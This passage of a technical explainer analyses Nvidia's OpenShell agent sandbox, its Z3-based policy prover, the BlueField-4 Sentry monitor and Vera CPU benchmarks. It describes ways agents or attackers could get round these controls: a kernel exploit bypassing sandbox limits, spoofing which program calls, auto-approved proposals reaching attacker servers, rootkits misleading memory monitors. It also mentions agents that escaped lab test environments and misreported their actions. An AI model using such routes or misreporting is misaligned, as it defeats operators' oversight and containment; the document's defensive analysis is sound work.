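The change matters because Nvidia's central claim is that OpenShell enforces policy outside the agent's reach. Before the 0.1 series, enforcement was separate from the agent's process but much less separate from the machine running it. Red Hat demonstrated the problem in July with a 732-byte Python script that exploited CVE-2026-31431, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary program corrupt the page cache, the kernel's copy of files in memory.

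Red Hat ran the exploit and its data-theft command against the same coding agent in three setups. With OpenShell alone, the theft failed, but the exploit altered a file that another container on the machine then read. With only a virtual machine around the agent, the exploit failed, but the command still stole the data. Using OpenShell and the virtual machine together stopped both the exploit and the theft. Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product used in the test, but the results are what one would expect from the two designs.

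The exploit got around OpenShell's limits without disabling the supervisor. But Red Hat warned that a kernel attack could corrupt the supervisor too, because it shared a kernel with the agent. Moving the supervisor doesn't remove that danger on Docker or Podman, where the two still share a kernel, but a microVM gives the agent its own kernel.

Even there, the supervisor relies on the launcher inside the sandbox to report which program is calling. An attacker who controlled the sandbox's kernel could presumably make `curl` look like Git and so get around rules about programs. The supervisor would still enforce the rules about destinations and content, because it makes the outside connections itself.

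Nvidia's claim is therefore much stronger for the current version than it was in the summer, provided the operator chooses the microVM or otherwise keeps the supervisor on a separate kernel. An agent can also influence its limits without bypassing any controls, because OpenShell lets agents propose new network rules. The gateway can approve a proposal automatically if the policy prover finds no risky new access in it.

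## How the policy prover checks what a policy permits

A policy grows as an agent's work requires more access, and a person who approves each rule separately can miss what the rules allow together. Suppose the billing agent has read-only access to GitHub's API. An operator later adds an uninspected connection to github.com so that Git can download code, and gives the agent a GitHub key that happens to permit writing. Each decision is reasonable, but together they let the agent push code despite the read-only rule.

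OpenShell's developers built the policy prover for cases where every layer of protection works correctly but nobody checks how the layers interact. The prover covers every request its model can describe, while ordinary tests cover only the requests someone thought of.

### How a solver compares two policies

The prover relies on Microsoft Research's *Z3*, a satisfiability solver, which looks for values that meet all of a given set of conditions. If a port number has to be above 500 and below 1,000, Z3 can return 501. If the number has to be above 1,000 and below 500, Z3 reports that the conditions are unsatisfiable, meaning that no number fits. It doesn't have to try every number, because the two conditions contradict each other. Basic solvers handle only true-or-false values, but Z3 can also work with numbers and text, such as ports and paths.

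To use the solver on policies, an organization first writes a ceiling, a policy stating the most that any agent may do. The prover then compares a candidate policy with the ceiling by looking for an exception:

```text
exists x:
  candidate_allows(x)
  AND NOT maximum_allows(x)
```

Here `x` is a single action. OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, a walkthrough of the first draft of this check, describes an action by its program, host, port, method and path, and by whether OpenShell inspects the traffic. If Z3 finds an `x` that the candidate permits and the ceiling doesn't, the candidate exceeds the ceiling and `x` is a counterexample. If no such `x` exists, the ceiling permits everything the candidate permits.

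### A worked example

Suppose the company's ceiling lets `curl` read from the ticket system and do nothing else. A developer proposes a policy that keeps this access and lets the agent comment on tickets.

| Variable | Ceiling | Rule the candidate adds | Action Z3 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | `/usr/bin/curl` | `/usr/bin/curl` | `/usr/bin/curl` |
| Host | `tickets.acme.example` | `tickets.acme.example` | `tickets.acme.example` |
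| Port | 443 | 443 | 443 |
| Method | GET, HEAD or OPTIONS | POST | POST |
| Path | Any | `/tickets/*/comments` | `/tickets/41/comments` |

The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Any action the candidate allows is either a read or a comment.
2. The ceiling allows every read on the list, so no read can satisfy the second half of the formula. This rules out all of them at once.
3. A comment uses a permitted program, host, port and path, but its method is POST, which the ceiling doesn't allow. A comment therefore satisfies both halves.
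4. Z3 fills in the remaining detail, the ticket number, with any value that fits.

The developer can now drop the comment rule or ask the security team to raise the ceiling. Without the rule, the formula has no solution and the candidate passes.

Ticket 41 is an arbitrary choice, and real counterexamples can look odd. In one of OpenShell's examples, Z3 returned the incomplete path `/repos/NVIDIA/`. Z3 also stops after finding one counterexample, so if the candidate allowed deletions as well as comments, the developer might learn of the deletions only after fixing the comment permission and rerunning the check.

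The `*` in the path stands for an unlimited number of tickets. The draft translates such patterns into regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of text, so that Z3 can check the whole set.

It also treats an uninspected connection as broader than an inspected one. A policy with the uninspected Git connection from the opening example would therefore exceed a ceiling that allows only inspected reads from GitHub.

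### The first two queries

The earliest version of the prover had no ceiling. In *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (2026), the developer zredlined, who signs the code as Alexander Watson, described two queries that it ran on a single policy:

- Can data leave the sandbox? The prover looked for uninspected connections and for programs whose protocols OpenShell can't inspect.
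- Can the agent write despite a read-only intent? The prover looked for a program and a credential that together made writing possible.

Both queries need information that isn't in the policy, so the prover also used a description of what each credential permits and a registry of what common programs can do. The registry started with nine programs, including Git and `curl`, and one online service, GitHub. In the opening example, the registry would show that Git can push, and the credential's description would show that the key permits it.

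The query about data leaving has a misleading name because it skips destinations where OpenShell inspects requests and enforces rules on them, even though permitted requests can also carry data out. A clean result means the prover found no uninspected route for data to leave.

### Judging the changes an agent requests

By June, Nvidia had connected the prover to the policy advisor, the optional feature through which agents propose new network rules. The gateway runs the prover on the policy before and after the proposed change and reports any new findings in four categories:

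| Finding | What the proposal would do | Example for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| `link_local_reach` | Reach the addresses where cloud machines obtain their own credentials | `curl` could connect to 169.254.169.254 |
| `l7_bypass_credentialed` | Let a program with an uninspectable protocol reach a host for which the agent has a credential | `ssh` could connect to github.com |
| `credential_reach_expansion` | Give a program its first access to such a host and port | `curl` could read from api.github.com |
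| `capability_expansion` | Add a method where a program already had such access | `gh` could send PUT as well as GET |

The prover does not rate the severity of its findings. OpenShell's developers argued that severity depends on the agent's job, since a write to GitHub may be routine for an agent that publishes releases but suspicious for one that only analyzes code. They wanted the prover to reliably describe the change and leave the judgment to people, or to AI reviewers that know the context. An agent can misdescribe its request, by mistake or because an attacker has misled it, but its explanation does not affect what the prover reports.

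A demonstration from 28 May shows why this is useful. In *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop* (2026), zredlined posted the log of a Codex agent that needed to read a public file and then save a document to GitHub. The gateway automatically approved the read in about a second. The agent then asked to let `curl` write one file to a repository. The prover reported that both `curl` and the Codex program would gain access to GitHub with a credential, although the agent's stated reason mentioned only `curl`. A reviewer relying on that reason would have missed the second program, but no person reviewed this request because the demonstration's script approved it.

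Three of the four categories of finding concern hosts for which the agent has a credential, and the fourth concerns a narrow set of special addresses. If a misled billing agent asked for access to an attacker's public server, it would have no credential for that server, so the proposal would produce no finding. Nvidia's guide calls a proposal without findings "provably safe under the model". Automatic approval is off by default, but if it were on, the gateway would approve the connection under the rules in the June guide, and the agent could send the billing code to the attacker's server.

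This gap is serious for anyone with confidential data because it removes much of the protection that default denial provides. It is also the best reason to set a ceiling. If the ceiling lists every host an agent may ever reach, the attacker's server fails the check whether or not a credential is involved. An organization without a ceiling should probably keep the default setting, which sends every proposal to a person.

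### What has shipped

The OpenShell project added the two original queries on 9 April by merging zredlined's code. Operators could then run them with the command `openshell policy prove`. The four checks on proposals were still in a draft in late May but appeared in Nvidia's June documentation.

The status of the ceiling check is less clear. zredlined submitted it as an experiment on 9 June in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (2026) and marked it "not merge-ready". By October, Nvidia presented a check against an "organization-defined ceiling" as the prover's main function. On its current product page, Nvidia adds that the check counts access that comes with the services an operator connects, and can return a concrete action that exceeds the ceiling. The page doesn't name the release that introduced the check or list the kinds of rules it can handle. Before relying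 on the check, an operator should submit a policy that plainly exceeds the ceiling and confirm that OpenShell rejects it.

The same June draft contained a "narrowness budget", which Nvidia's later descriptions of the prover don't mention. It deals with requests that fit under the ceiling but are much broader than the agent needs. The prover identifies what a proposal adds to the current policy, and ordinary code then scores it:

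| Feature of the proposal | Points |
|---|---|
| A new permission | 1 |
| A wildcard for one part of a path | 2 |
| A wildcard in a host or program name | 3 |
| A wildcard covering any number of parts | 6 |
| Uninspected access where the policy had inspected access | 8 |

The strictest budget allows one new permission and one point in total. If OpenShell refused the billing agent's request to read ticket 41, the agent could ask for access to that ticket, which would score 1. Asking for `/tickets/**`, which covers everything below that path, would score 7 and exceed the budget. This would discourage needlessly broad requests, but the score measures breadth, not danger, so an uninspected connection to one entirely new host also scores 1.

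*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) announced on 9 November that OpenShell was adopting Cedar, a language from Amazon, for writing policies. One reason was that Cedar makes comparing policies decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches a yes or a no. Z3 sometimes returns "unknown" instead, and the June draft then has to withhold approval. Raman lists the prover as future work.

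Amazon used solvers to check access policies before OpenShell existed, and Watson's *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (2026) treats that work as a precedent. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek et al., 2024) describes Amazon's Zelkova service, which translates policies into logic to answer questions such as whether a policy allows public access. In August, Google introduced a verifier for CEL, a language for writing short conditions that is used in the rules of Kubernetes and other systems. In one example from Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), an engineer assumes that every port is either above 1024 or no higher than 80, and the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample. OpenShell's prover applies the same method in a setting that is harder in one respect, because the agent under control can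 request changes to the policy while it works.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only what the model includes. The June draft couldn't handle rules that deny specific requests, limits on query parameters, GraphQL and MCP rules, or ranges of numeric addresses. It returned "unsupported" for these, and the gateway was supposed to treat that result as a refusal. This is the right way to fail, but a company that controls its agents mainly through MCP rules would have got no proof. The formula's variables describe only network requests, so the comparison doesn't cover the sandbox's file rules.

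The model can also contain mistakes or simplifications. In May, the checks on proposals recorded whether a credential was present but not what it permitted, so a read-only key produced the same findings as one that could delete repositories. That simplification errs toward caution, but if the list of programs whose protocols can't be inspected is missing an entry, the prover could miss a route that the agent can use.

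Even a correct model doesn't show that the supervisor enforces the policy correctly. If the prover and the supervisor interpreted a wildcard differently, Z3 could prove that a policy stays under the ceiling while the supervisor let through a request that exceeds it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that a containment layer enforces its boundary whatever the AI outputs. That proof also depends on a model, but it covers the enforcement layer, whose correctness OpenShell's prover doesn't check.

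The formula describes one action at a time, so it can't express a rule about the order of actions, such as a ban on posting to outside services after the agent has read customer records. Raman says another reason for adopting Cedar is that it offers a path to "temporal policies", which would cover rules of this kind.

Finally, the prover takes the ceiling as given. If the security team sets a ceiling that allows writing to every repository, a policy that allows the same will pass. If the ceiling lets the billing agent comment on tickets, the proof still holds if the agent pastes a customer's bank details into a comment.

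## How Sentry watches and contains agents from separate hardware

OpenShell's sandbox and supervisor usually run on the same host computer, so an attacker who takes over the host's kernel can tamper with both. Sentry is meant to keep working even then, because it runs on separate hardware.

Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a card with its own processor, memory and operating system. Security engineers call this a separate trust domain, because controlling the host doesn't automatically give control of the card. An agent that gained root access on the host could stop any program there, including a conventional security monitor, but it would have to break into the card separately. Cloud companies face the same problem when they rent out whole machines, since the customer then controls the operating system. Nvidia designed BlueField Astra, the card's control layer, for that situation, and it adds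 no new dependence on the host's operating system.

In its October post on Sentry, Nvidia (2026) also describes the software as unknown to the agent. Operators shouldn't rely on that, because Nvidia has published how Sentry works and an agent can learn something from every refused request.

### The path to the model

BlueField-4 sits on the only network path from the agent's node to the model, so Sentry can inspect every call without relying on the agent to report its actions. An agent with root access could ignore a proxy setting on the host, but its traffic would still pass through the card.

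This works only if agents have no other route to a model or the internet. WWT, a company that designs and installs data center systems, lists the parts of a Vera Rubin NVL72 compute tray, one of the machines that run the models: two Vera CPUs, four Rubin GPUs, one BlueField-4 and four ConnectX-9 network cards. The ConnectX cards link GPUs in different machines. Data centers use InfiniBand, a fast type of network, for such links. WWT says Sentry's memory-reading component supplies metadata for InfiniBand, which is much less than the content of the messages. Whoever builds the installation has to make sure that none of these links gives an agent another route.

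### How DOCA Tower inspects traffic

DOCA Tower is Sentry's gateway for agent traffic. Nvidia built it on Envoy, an open-source proxy (a program that receives network traffic and passes it on). Tower is a transparent proxy, so programs don't need to be configured to use it.

Tower decrypts requests the same way OpenShell's supervisor does, so the software on the host has to accept Tower's certificate too. Both may decrypt the same request from the billing agent, first the supervisor on the Vera CPU and then Tower on BlueField.

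Tower checks requests using Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that takes a structured description of a request, with details such as its source, destination and method, then applies the operator's rules and returns a decision. Tower inspects traffic in both directions. A model proposes actions as text in its replies, so Tower could in principle stop a dangerous one before the harness carries it out.

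Some of these checks repeat the supervisor's, which is useful because Tower's rules still apply if an attacker disables the supervisor. But the operator has to maintain two sets of rules. If someone adds a tool to the OpenShell policy but doesn't update Tower's rules, the agent's requests to use it may fail at the card. Nvidia describes the policy prover as a check on OpenShell's policies, so Tower's rules probably need separate testing.

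### How DOCA Argus reads the host's memory

Network traffic doesn't reliably show which program sent a request or whether someone has altered that program. Sentry gets this information from DOCA Argus, which runs on the card and reads the host's memory, where the kernel keeps records of running programs and their open files. Argus reads these records directly rather than through the kernel, which matters because an attacker who controls the kernel can make it return false data.

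Argus needs a map to interpret the host's raw memory, which is a long series of bytes. According to Nvidia's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation*, the operator generates one file describing the host's memory regions and another describing the kernel's symbols, which show where the kernel keeps its records, and copies both to the card. The operator has to repeat this after kernel updates. OpenShell's sandbox depends on a kernel with the latest security fixes, but each fix can leave Argus with an outdated map. When Nvidia launched Argus in 2025, it advertised the software as needing no integration with the host, which is fair for daily monitoring but not for setup.

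In one example from TrendAI's *Driving Security at the Speed of AI Agents with NVIDIA DOCA*, an unauthorized process tries to change a protected settings file under `/etc/ai_agent`. Argus detects that the process has opened the file for writing and reports the process's command line, the file's path, the user and the container. In another example, a process tries to read a model that belongs to a different customer. Argus reports the attempt, but DOCA Vault, a separate service on the card for protecting sensitive data, blocks it.

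An attacker on the host can't simply switch Argus off, but can try to mislead it. Someone who controls the kernel can alter the kernel's records, for example by removing a program from the list of running processes. Rootkits, malware that hides inside the operating system, have done this for decades. Argus might find the program by comparing several kinds of records, but reading memory from outside doesn't guarantee that the records are accurate.

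### Classifiers and the Groq 3 LPX figure

Rules work well for things an operator can state exactly, such as a permitted destination. They are less useful if the billing agent gradually moves from fixing a fault to collecting customer records and each request is allowed on its own. Nvidia therefore uses specialized AI models to classify the agent's communications and look for changes in its behavior.

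These classifiers can work inline or out-of-band. An inline classifier holds each message until it has checked it, so it can block a harmful one before delivery, but it delays every message. An out-of-band classifier checks a copy while the original continues to its destination. This adds little or no delay, but the recipient may already have acted on a message by the time the classifier flags it.

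Faster classifiers make inline checking more practical. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that agent safety and security models from CrowdStrike, Cisco, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and TrendAI had run up to 20 times faster on Groq 3 LPX, an Nvidia platform for running AI models quickly, than on "existing systems". The announcement's summary doesn't identify those systems. A twentyfold speedup would, for example, cut a classifier's time per message from 200 milliseconds to 10, a delay many agents could tolerate.

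The figure measures the speed of the security companies' models, not their accuracy or the speed of Sentry's whole response. Groq 3 LPX is separate hardware from BlueField-4, so a message has to travel there and the verdict has to travel back.

### What quarantine stops

Nvidia calls Sentry's enforcement "in-silicon", meaning the card's own circuits carry it out. Network hardware of this kind forwards or drops data according to a table of rules. Once Sentry adds a rule against an agent, the chip can drop that agent's traffic without help from software on the host.

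Cutting off the model keeps the agent from choosing new actions, but it doesn't end programs the agent has already started. If the billing agent has launched a script that deletes files from its working folder, the script can keep running without a network connection until OpenShell or an operator stops it. Gibson quotes Nvidia's wording as "quarantines and stops", but if an attacker controls the host's kernel, stopping programs is much harder to guarantee than stopping traffic.

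The operator also has to decide how much to cut off. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Factory* describes feeding Argus data into the company's Cortex platform, which can automatically isolate a compromised node. Isolating a node interrupts every agent on it, so it is excessive if one agent has broken a rule and the kernel is still sound. It is the better choice if an attacker may control the kernel, because the attacker could send traffic through another agent's connection.

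### Combining network and memory evidence

A malicious program can send a request that looks normal to Tower. Argus may find an unfamiliar program without being able to detect what it is sending. Nvidia therefore combines the two kinds of evidence, using container hashes, process integrity and approved software lists.

| Check | What it compares | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
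| Container hash | The container's cryptographic fingerprint with an approved one | A replaced or altered container image | A program added after launch |
| Process integrity | A running program with its expected state | Code injected into the program | A harmful script run by an unaltered Python |
| Approved software list | The software present with a bill of materials | An unexpected program | An approved program put to a bad use |

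A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. Operators can use it to define what should be in an agent's container.

Open Policy Agent has its own rule language, Rego. A rule that uses both kinds of evidence might look like this, with field names invented for the example:

```rego
package billing_agent

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.destination == "models.acme.example"
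    input.container_hash in data.approved_hashes
    input.unexpected_processes == 0
}
```

The `default` line refuses any request that no other rule allows. The rule below it allows a request only if the request is going to the company's model service, the container has an approved fingerprint, and Argus has found no unexpected programs in the container. The same call to the model could therefore succeed once and fail a minute later because something in the agent's container had changed.

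### Attested telemetry and tamper-evident records

Attested telemetry is a stream of measurements and events that a monitor sends out with cryptographic evidence of their source. Typically, a chip measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that stays inside the hardware. A company's security team can then check that a report came from a genuine card running the expected software, rather than from a program on the host impersonating Sentry.

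Sentry also keeps tamper-evident records on the card, where they would survive if an attacker erased the host's logs. Tamper-evident records commonly include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry invalidates every later hash. Someone who controls the card might still delete the records, so it is sensible to send copies to a separate system promptly.

These protections are valuable after an incident. In its September post, Nvidia noted that some agents that had recently escaped from AI laboratories' test environments also misreported what they had done. Sentry's records don't rely on the agent's account. But attestation only establishes where a report came from, so if a rootkit causes Argus to report something false, the card will still sign the report.

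### From an unexpected program to quarantine

Suppose the billing agent installs a testing package in which an attacker has hidden a program called `cachesync`. The program exploits a kernel flaw to get around OpenShell's limits and tries to send the billing code to an outside server. With rules written for this situation, Sentry's parts would respond roughly as follows:

1. **Observed in memory:** Argus finds a process from the agent's container that isn't on the approved software list. It reports the program's command line and file path, the user and the container.
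2. **Observed on the network:** Tower receives a request from the same container to a server that the rules don't allow.
3. **Decided:** The rules refuse the request because of its destination. The unapproved program and the forbidden request together trigger a quarantine, with no need for a classifier.
4. **Blocked:** Tower doesn't forward the billing code. The card then drops the container's other traffic, including its calls to the model.
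5. **Recorded:** The card keeps the memory report, the refused request, the decision and the time of the quarantine, and passes them to the company's security platform.

The company would still have to clean up the host, where `cachesync` may be running and may have altered other containers.

The outcome would be less certain if `cachesync` sent the code to GitHub, an approved destination. Tower might not detect a problem with the request, so blocking it would depend on Argus finding the program first and on a rule to block requests when it does. If the operator had chosen only to be alerted about unapproved programs, the code would leave the company.

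### What "milliseconds" measures

Nvidia has described the start of Sentry's quarantine time in different ways. According to the October release, as Gibson reports it, Sentry stops an agent in milliseconds if the agent "attempts to move outside its software boundary". Nvidia instead refers to the moment "when policy violations are detected" in the summary of its technical post, and to a response to "detected threats" on its cybersecurity page. The release seems to include detection time, which the other two descriptions could leave out.

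The difference matters because the full response has several parts:

```text
total time = time to notice + time to judge + time to cut off
```

Changing a rule in network hardware can plausibly take milliseconds, and checking a request against a short list of destinations can also be fast. Noticing a new program in memory may take longer because Argus waits between scans. According to Nvidia's documentation, an operator can set this delay in milliseconds, seconds or minutes. With a half-second delay, a program could run for about that long before the next scan began, even if cutting it off then took only five milliseconds. A slow classifier would add more time.

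Nvidia also advertises threat detection up to 1,000 times faster than "software-only agentless approaches", meaning tools that monitor a machine without installing a program on it. This doesn't establish a response in milliseconds, because a tool 1,000 times faster than one that took an hour would still take 3.6 seconds.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a test supporting the millisecond figure, with or without a classifier, and there seems to be no independent measurement. Pogorelec attributes the figure to the company and cites no test. She also reports Nvidia as saying that ServiceNow's AI Passport, a separate integration, lets a business revoke an agent's access across software and hardware "within seconds".

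A response within a few milliseconds is fast enough to stop most agents before their next step, because a model usually takes much longer to produce one, but it may be too slow to stop a data theft already in progress. A connection carrying 10 gigabits per second can transfer 12.5 megabytes in 10 milliseconds, which is more than the source code of many programs. Preventing such a theft requires a check that holds the data before it leaves.

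### Where 20% more agent capacity could come from

Gibson also quotes Nvidia's claim that Sentry on BlueField-4 "boosts agent capacity by up to 20%". Her account of the release gives no baseline. Nvidia is probably comparing it with a server that does the same security work on its own CPU. Moving that work to the card would leave more of the CPU for agents.

Traffic inspection takes enough time and computing power to make this plausible. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (Brandner, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which service proxies, a category that includes Envoy, increased request delay by up to 185% and CPU use by 41% to 92%. Those studies covered services that exchange messages inside data centers, so the figures don't apply directly to agents.

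If security work uses a share *s* of the CPU and the card takes over all of it, the capacity available for agents grows by *s*/(1 − *s*). A 20% gain would mean that the work had been using about 17% of the CPU, which is believable for a server that decrypts and inspects everything. But a company that previously did no such inspection would gain no capacity from Sentry, because it would have no work to move. OpenShell's supervisor also still uses the host's CPU for its own checks.

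Beeline, built by Brandner and colleagues, one of whom works at Nvidia, is a cheaper way to reduce the delay from these checks. It enforces many of the same kinds of rules inside the Linux kernel, and it reduced the median delay of realistic applications by up to six times compared with leading proxy systems. Beeline would suit an operator who mainly wants faster checks, but because it runs in the host's kernel, it is vulnerable to the kernel attacks that Sentry is meant to withstand.

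### False alarms

Coding agents create and run new programs as part of their work. If the approved software list covers only what was in the container at launch, a newly compiled test program could look like an intrusion. If the operator instead approves the compiler and everything it produces, an attacker can use the compiler too. This kind of monitoring suits agents with narrow, repetitive jobs much better.

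False alarms do more harm when quarantine is automatic. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 model calls during a long job and a classifier wrongly flags one call in 10,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%. An operator could require a second piece of evidence, such as an unexpected program, before quarantining an agent, but an attack that produced only one warning sign would then continue. Operators could reasonably begin with alerts alone and turn on automatic quarantine for the rules that prove reliable.

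### Decrypted data and actions outside the path

Tower handles the content of the agent's calls to its model, which can include source code, customer details and internal documents. Since OpenShell's supervisor inserts real credentials before sending a request, Tower's decrypted copy presumably contains those too, which would make the card another place where someone could steal them. An operator should limit what Sentry stores and forwards, particularly if its records go to an outside security company.

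Sentry can inspect only traffic that crosses the BlueField card. An agent might delete its own working files or pass data to another agent on the same node without sending anything through the card. Argus may find traces of such actions in memory, but Tower can't block requests that don't reach it.

Tower also can't inspect everything that models hosted elsewhere do. The diagram in Nvidia's technical post places Sentry between the agent and models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the billing agent calls one of these models over the internet, Tower can inspect the request and the reply. But some providers also let their models search the web or run code on the provider's machines. Those actions don't pass through the card, so Tower can inspect only what the provider sends back. If the harness also runs at the provider, the company's BlueField card may not be involved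 until the agent contacts one of the company's own systems.

### Trust in the card's own software

A separate computer can still have flaws. Tower has to process whatever an agent sends, so a hostile agent could try to craft a request that exploits a mistake in Envoy or in Nvidia's additions to it. An attacker who took over the BlueField card might gain access to the decrypted traffic and the host's memory, and could also turn off the quarantine. BlueField therefore needs prompt updates and tightly restricted administrator access, with credentials kept off the host.

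*Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) notes that in 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, software that gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw let an attacker escape from a container. It wasn't in BlueField or Sentry, but it is a reason not to treat Nvidia's security software as infallible. Separate hardware protects the monitor from a compromised host, but Nvidia makes OpenShell, the Vera CPU and the card that monitors them, so a mistake repeated in both layers could defeat both. A company with especially valuable data should therefore add a control from another supplier, such as a firewall beyond the card that limits where the whole node can connect.

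## What the Vera and Rubin hardware contributes

Almost all of the security described so far comes from OpenShell and BlueField-4. The Vera CPU and the Vera Rubin NVL72 mainly make agents faster and cheaper to run. Reported gains range from about 11% over a rival CPU to 30-fold over an older GPU system, but the workload and baseline vary between figures.

### Why agents need two kinds of processor

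A GPU does thousands of similar calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic inside an AI model. Compiling a program or running a test involves many small decisions that depend on earlier ones, and a CPU handles those better. In an example from Nvidia's technical introduction to Vera, the model on the GPU proposes compiling and running a small program, and the CPU does both.

An agent's task alternates between the CPU and the GPU, so a delay on either one lengthens the task. While the billing agent's tests run, the GPU does no work for that agent. In a busy service it can process other agents' requests, but the billing agent's context still takes up GPU memory or has to move to slower storage.

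Delays matter more in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many tasks and software adjusts it according to its scores. Each attempt may need dozens of tool calls in sequence, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* explains that slow sandboxes leave GPUs idle. Hannah Coutand, who directs product marketing for Vera, said Nvidia built the chip because CPUs were becoming a bottleneck, as Gayton (2026) reports in *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure*.

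### What each part of Vera is for

Vera has 88 cores, each of which can run its own program. Nvidia designed the cores itself and calls them Olympus. A "coherency fabric" connects them to each other and to a shared cache, a small store of fast memory. The main memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type.

| Part of Vera | Nvidia's claim | Agent work that benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Each Olympus core | Up to 50% more instructions per clock cycle than Grace, its previous CPU | Compiling code or running one long test |
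| 88 cores together | Cores stay fast when all are busy | Hosting many sandboxes |
| Coherency fabric | 50% faster transfers between cores than on CPUs made from several pieces of silicon | Tools whose parts exchange data constantly |
| LPDDR5X memory | Up to 1.2 terabytes per second | Database queries and other work on large data |

A single agent benefits most from faster individual cores. Nvidia argues that extra cores can't shorten a step inside one agent's loop, because each action depends on the previous result. In its records of 163,594 agent sessions, Nvidia found long sequential chains with occasional bursts of parallel work. Extra cores help during those bursts, such as when an agent runs several tests at once, and they let an operator host more agents.

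The memory also uses less power. Nvidia says it draws under 30 watts per CPU, compared with well over 100 for ordinary DDR5 server memory. In a rack of 256 CPUs, saving 70 watts per CPU would reduce power use by about 18 kilowatts.

### What the NVL72 does

The NVL72 combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs and runs the models. Nvidia sells a separate rack of Vera CPUs for the agents' sandboxes.

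Agents put heavy demands on GPUs because their context keeps growing. In the test sessions that Nvidia (2026) describes, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The GPU must read stored data about that context to generate each new token, so memory speed matters. According to StorageReview, a Rubin GPU reads its memory at about 22 terabytes per second, compared with about 8 for Blackwell Ultra, the previous generation.

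### Twice as fast as which x86 chip?

Most Intel and AMD server processors use the x86 instruction set. According to Gibson, Nvidia claimed in the October release that Vera delivers "2x the performance of x86 processors", without limiting the claim to any task. In its technical post, Nvidia makes a narrower claim of "up to 2x" on critical agent tasks. It doesn't identify the x86 chip in either document.

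A later comparison, for a 100-megawatt data center, suggests why the broader wording is a problem. In *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds*, Coutand (2026) reports that Vera ran agents twice as fast as the most energy-efficient x86 CPU. She also reports that Vera ran 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 CPU, but she gives no speed ratio against that chip and names neither x86 CPU.

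Nvidia's figure of 1.8 has a clearer baseline. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results*, says it comes from a comparison with a 128-core AMD EPYC Turin on the agent workloads in the SPEC 2026 benchmark suite. He cautions that the agent tests are new and have few submissions.

Several of Nvidia's customers have also tested Vera. Of the figures below, CoreWeave's come from Nvidia's technical post, Perplexity's and Prime Intellect's from Burke, Daytona's from Coutand, and Modal's from EconoTimes' *Modal Plans Nvidia Vera CPUs for AI Sandboxes After Throughput Tests* (2026). DeepInfra published its own.

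| Tester | Workload | Baseline | Vera's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Starting sandboxes | An unnamed "leading" x86 CPU | More than 3 times faster |
| CoreWeave | Completing an agent loop | The same CPU | 1.8 times faster |
| Perplexity | Finishing jobs in sandboxes | Its x86 production systems | 1.5 times faster |
| Perplexity | Starting many sandboxes together | Its x86 production systems | 1.9 times faster |
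| Prime Intellect | Sandbox work per CPU in reinforcement learning | Unnamed x86 CPUs | 30% more |
| DeepInfra | Orchestration steps | An x86 baseline, from a field of AMD and Intel chips | 2.2 times faster |
| Daytona | Starting 1,000 sandboxes | Unnamed x86 hardware | 10.8 seconds, against 88.4 |
| Modal | Tasks under heavy load | An Intel Granite Rapids server | Up to twice as many |

Vera's lead tends to be larger for starting sandboxes than for running the work inside them. DeepInfra's test is one of the more careful ones because the company fixed the basis of comparison before measuring Vera. The test gave every chip exactly 20 cores, so it compares individual cores fairly but doesn't show the advantage of a rival chip with many more cores.

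### How many agents fit in a rack

CoreWeave also reported that a single rack supported over 11,000 agent environments at once. Nvidia's post doesn't give the number of CPUs in that rack. The standard Vera rack holds up to 256 CPUs, and Nvidia rates it for more than 22,500 environments.

```text
256 CPUs × 88 cores = 22,528 cores
22,528 cores ÷ 22,500 environments = about 1 core each
22,528 cores ÷ 11,000 environments = about 2 cores each

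128 CPUs × 88 cores = 11,264 cores
11,264 cores ÷ 11,000 environments = about 1 core each
```

The 22,500 figure looks like a count of cores, which is consistent with Nvidia's remark that operators often give each environment its own core. CoreWeave's figure would fit either a full rack with two cores per environment or a half-size rack with one.

A rack could hold many more agents than this if most of them were waiting for a model. Daytona ran 2,000 sandboxes at once, apparently on one Vera CPU, or about 23 per core. Together they finished 12.7 jobs per second, or one per sandbox about every 157 seconds. Memory might run out before processing capacity. StorageReview reports that the full rack has 400 terabytes of memory, or about 18 gigabytes for each of 22,500 environments. At Daytona's density, each environment would have about 0.8 gigabytes, which is tight for compiling a large program.

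### What a faster CPU does for a whole task

Suppose the billing agent takes 40 steps to fix a fault. Each step needs 9 seconds of model time and 6 seconds of compiling and testing, so the task takes 10 minutes. With a CPU that is 1.8 times as fast:

```text
before: 6 minutes (model) + 4 minutes (CPU)       = 10 minutes
after:  6 minutes (model) + 4 ÷ 1.8 minutes (CPU) = 8.2 minutes
```

The task takes 18% less time, although the CPU is 80% faster. The saving depends on how the time divides:

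| Share of the original 10 minutes on the CPU | New total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.1 minutes | 9% |
| 40% | 8.2 minutes | 18% |
| 80% | 6.4 minutes | 36% |

Faster GPUs make the CPU more important. If new GPUs cut the billing agent's model time from 6 minutes to 2, the CPU's 4 minutes would be two-thirds of the task, and the faster CPU would then reduce the total time by 30%. This supports Nvidia's argument that CPUs are becoming a bottleneck, at least for agents that do a lot of compiling and testing.

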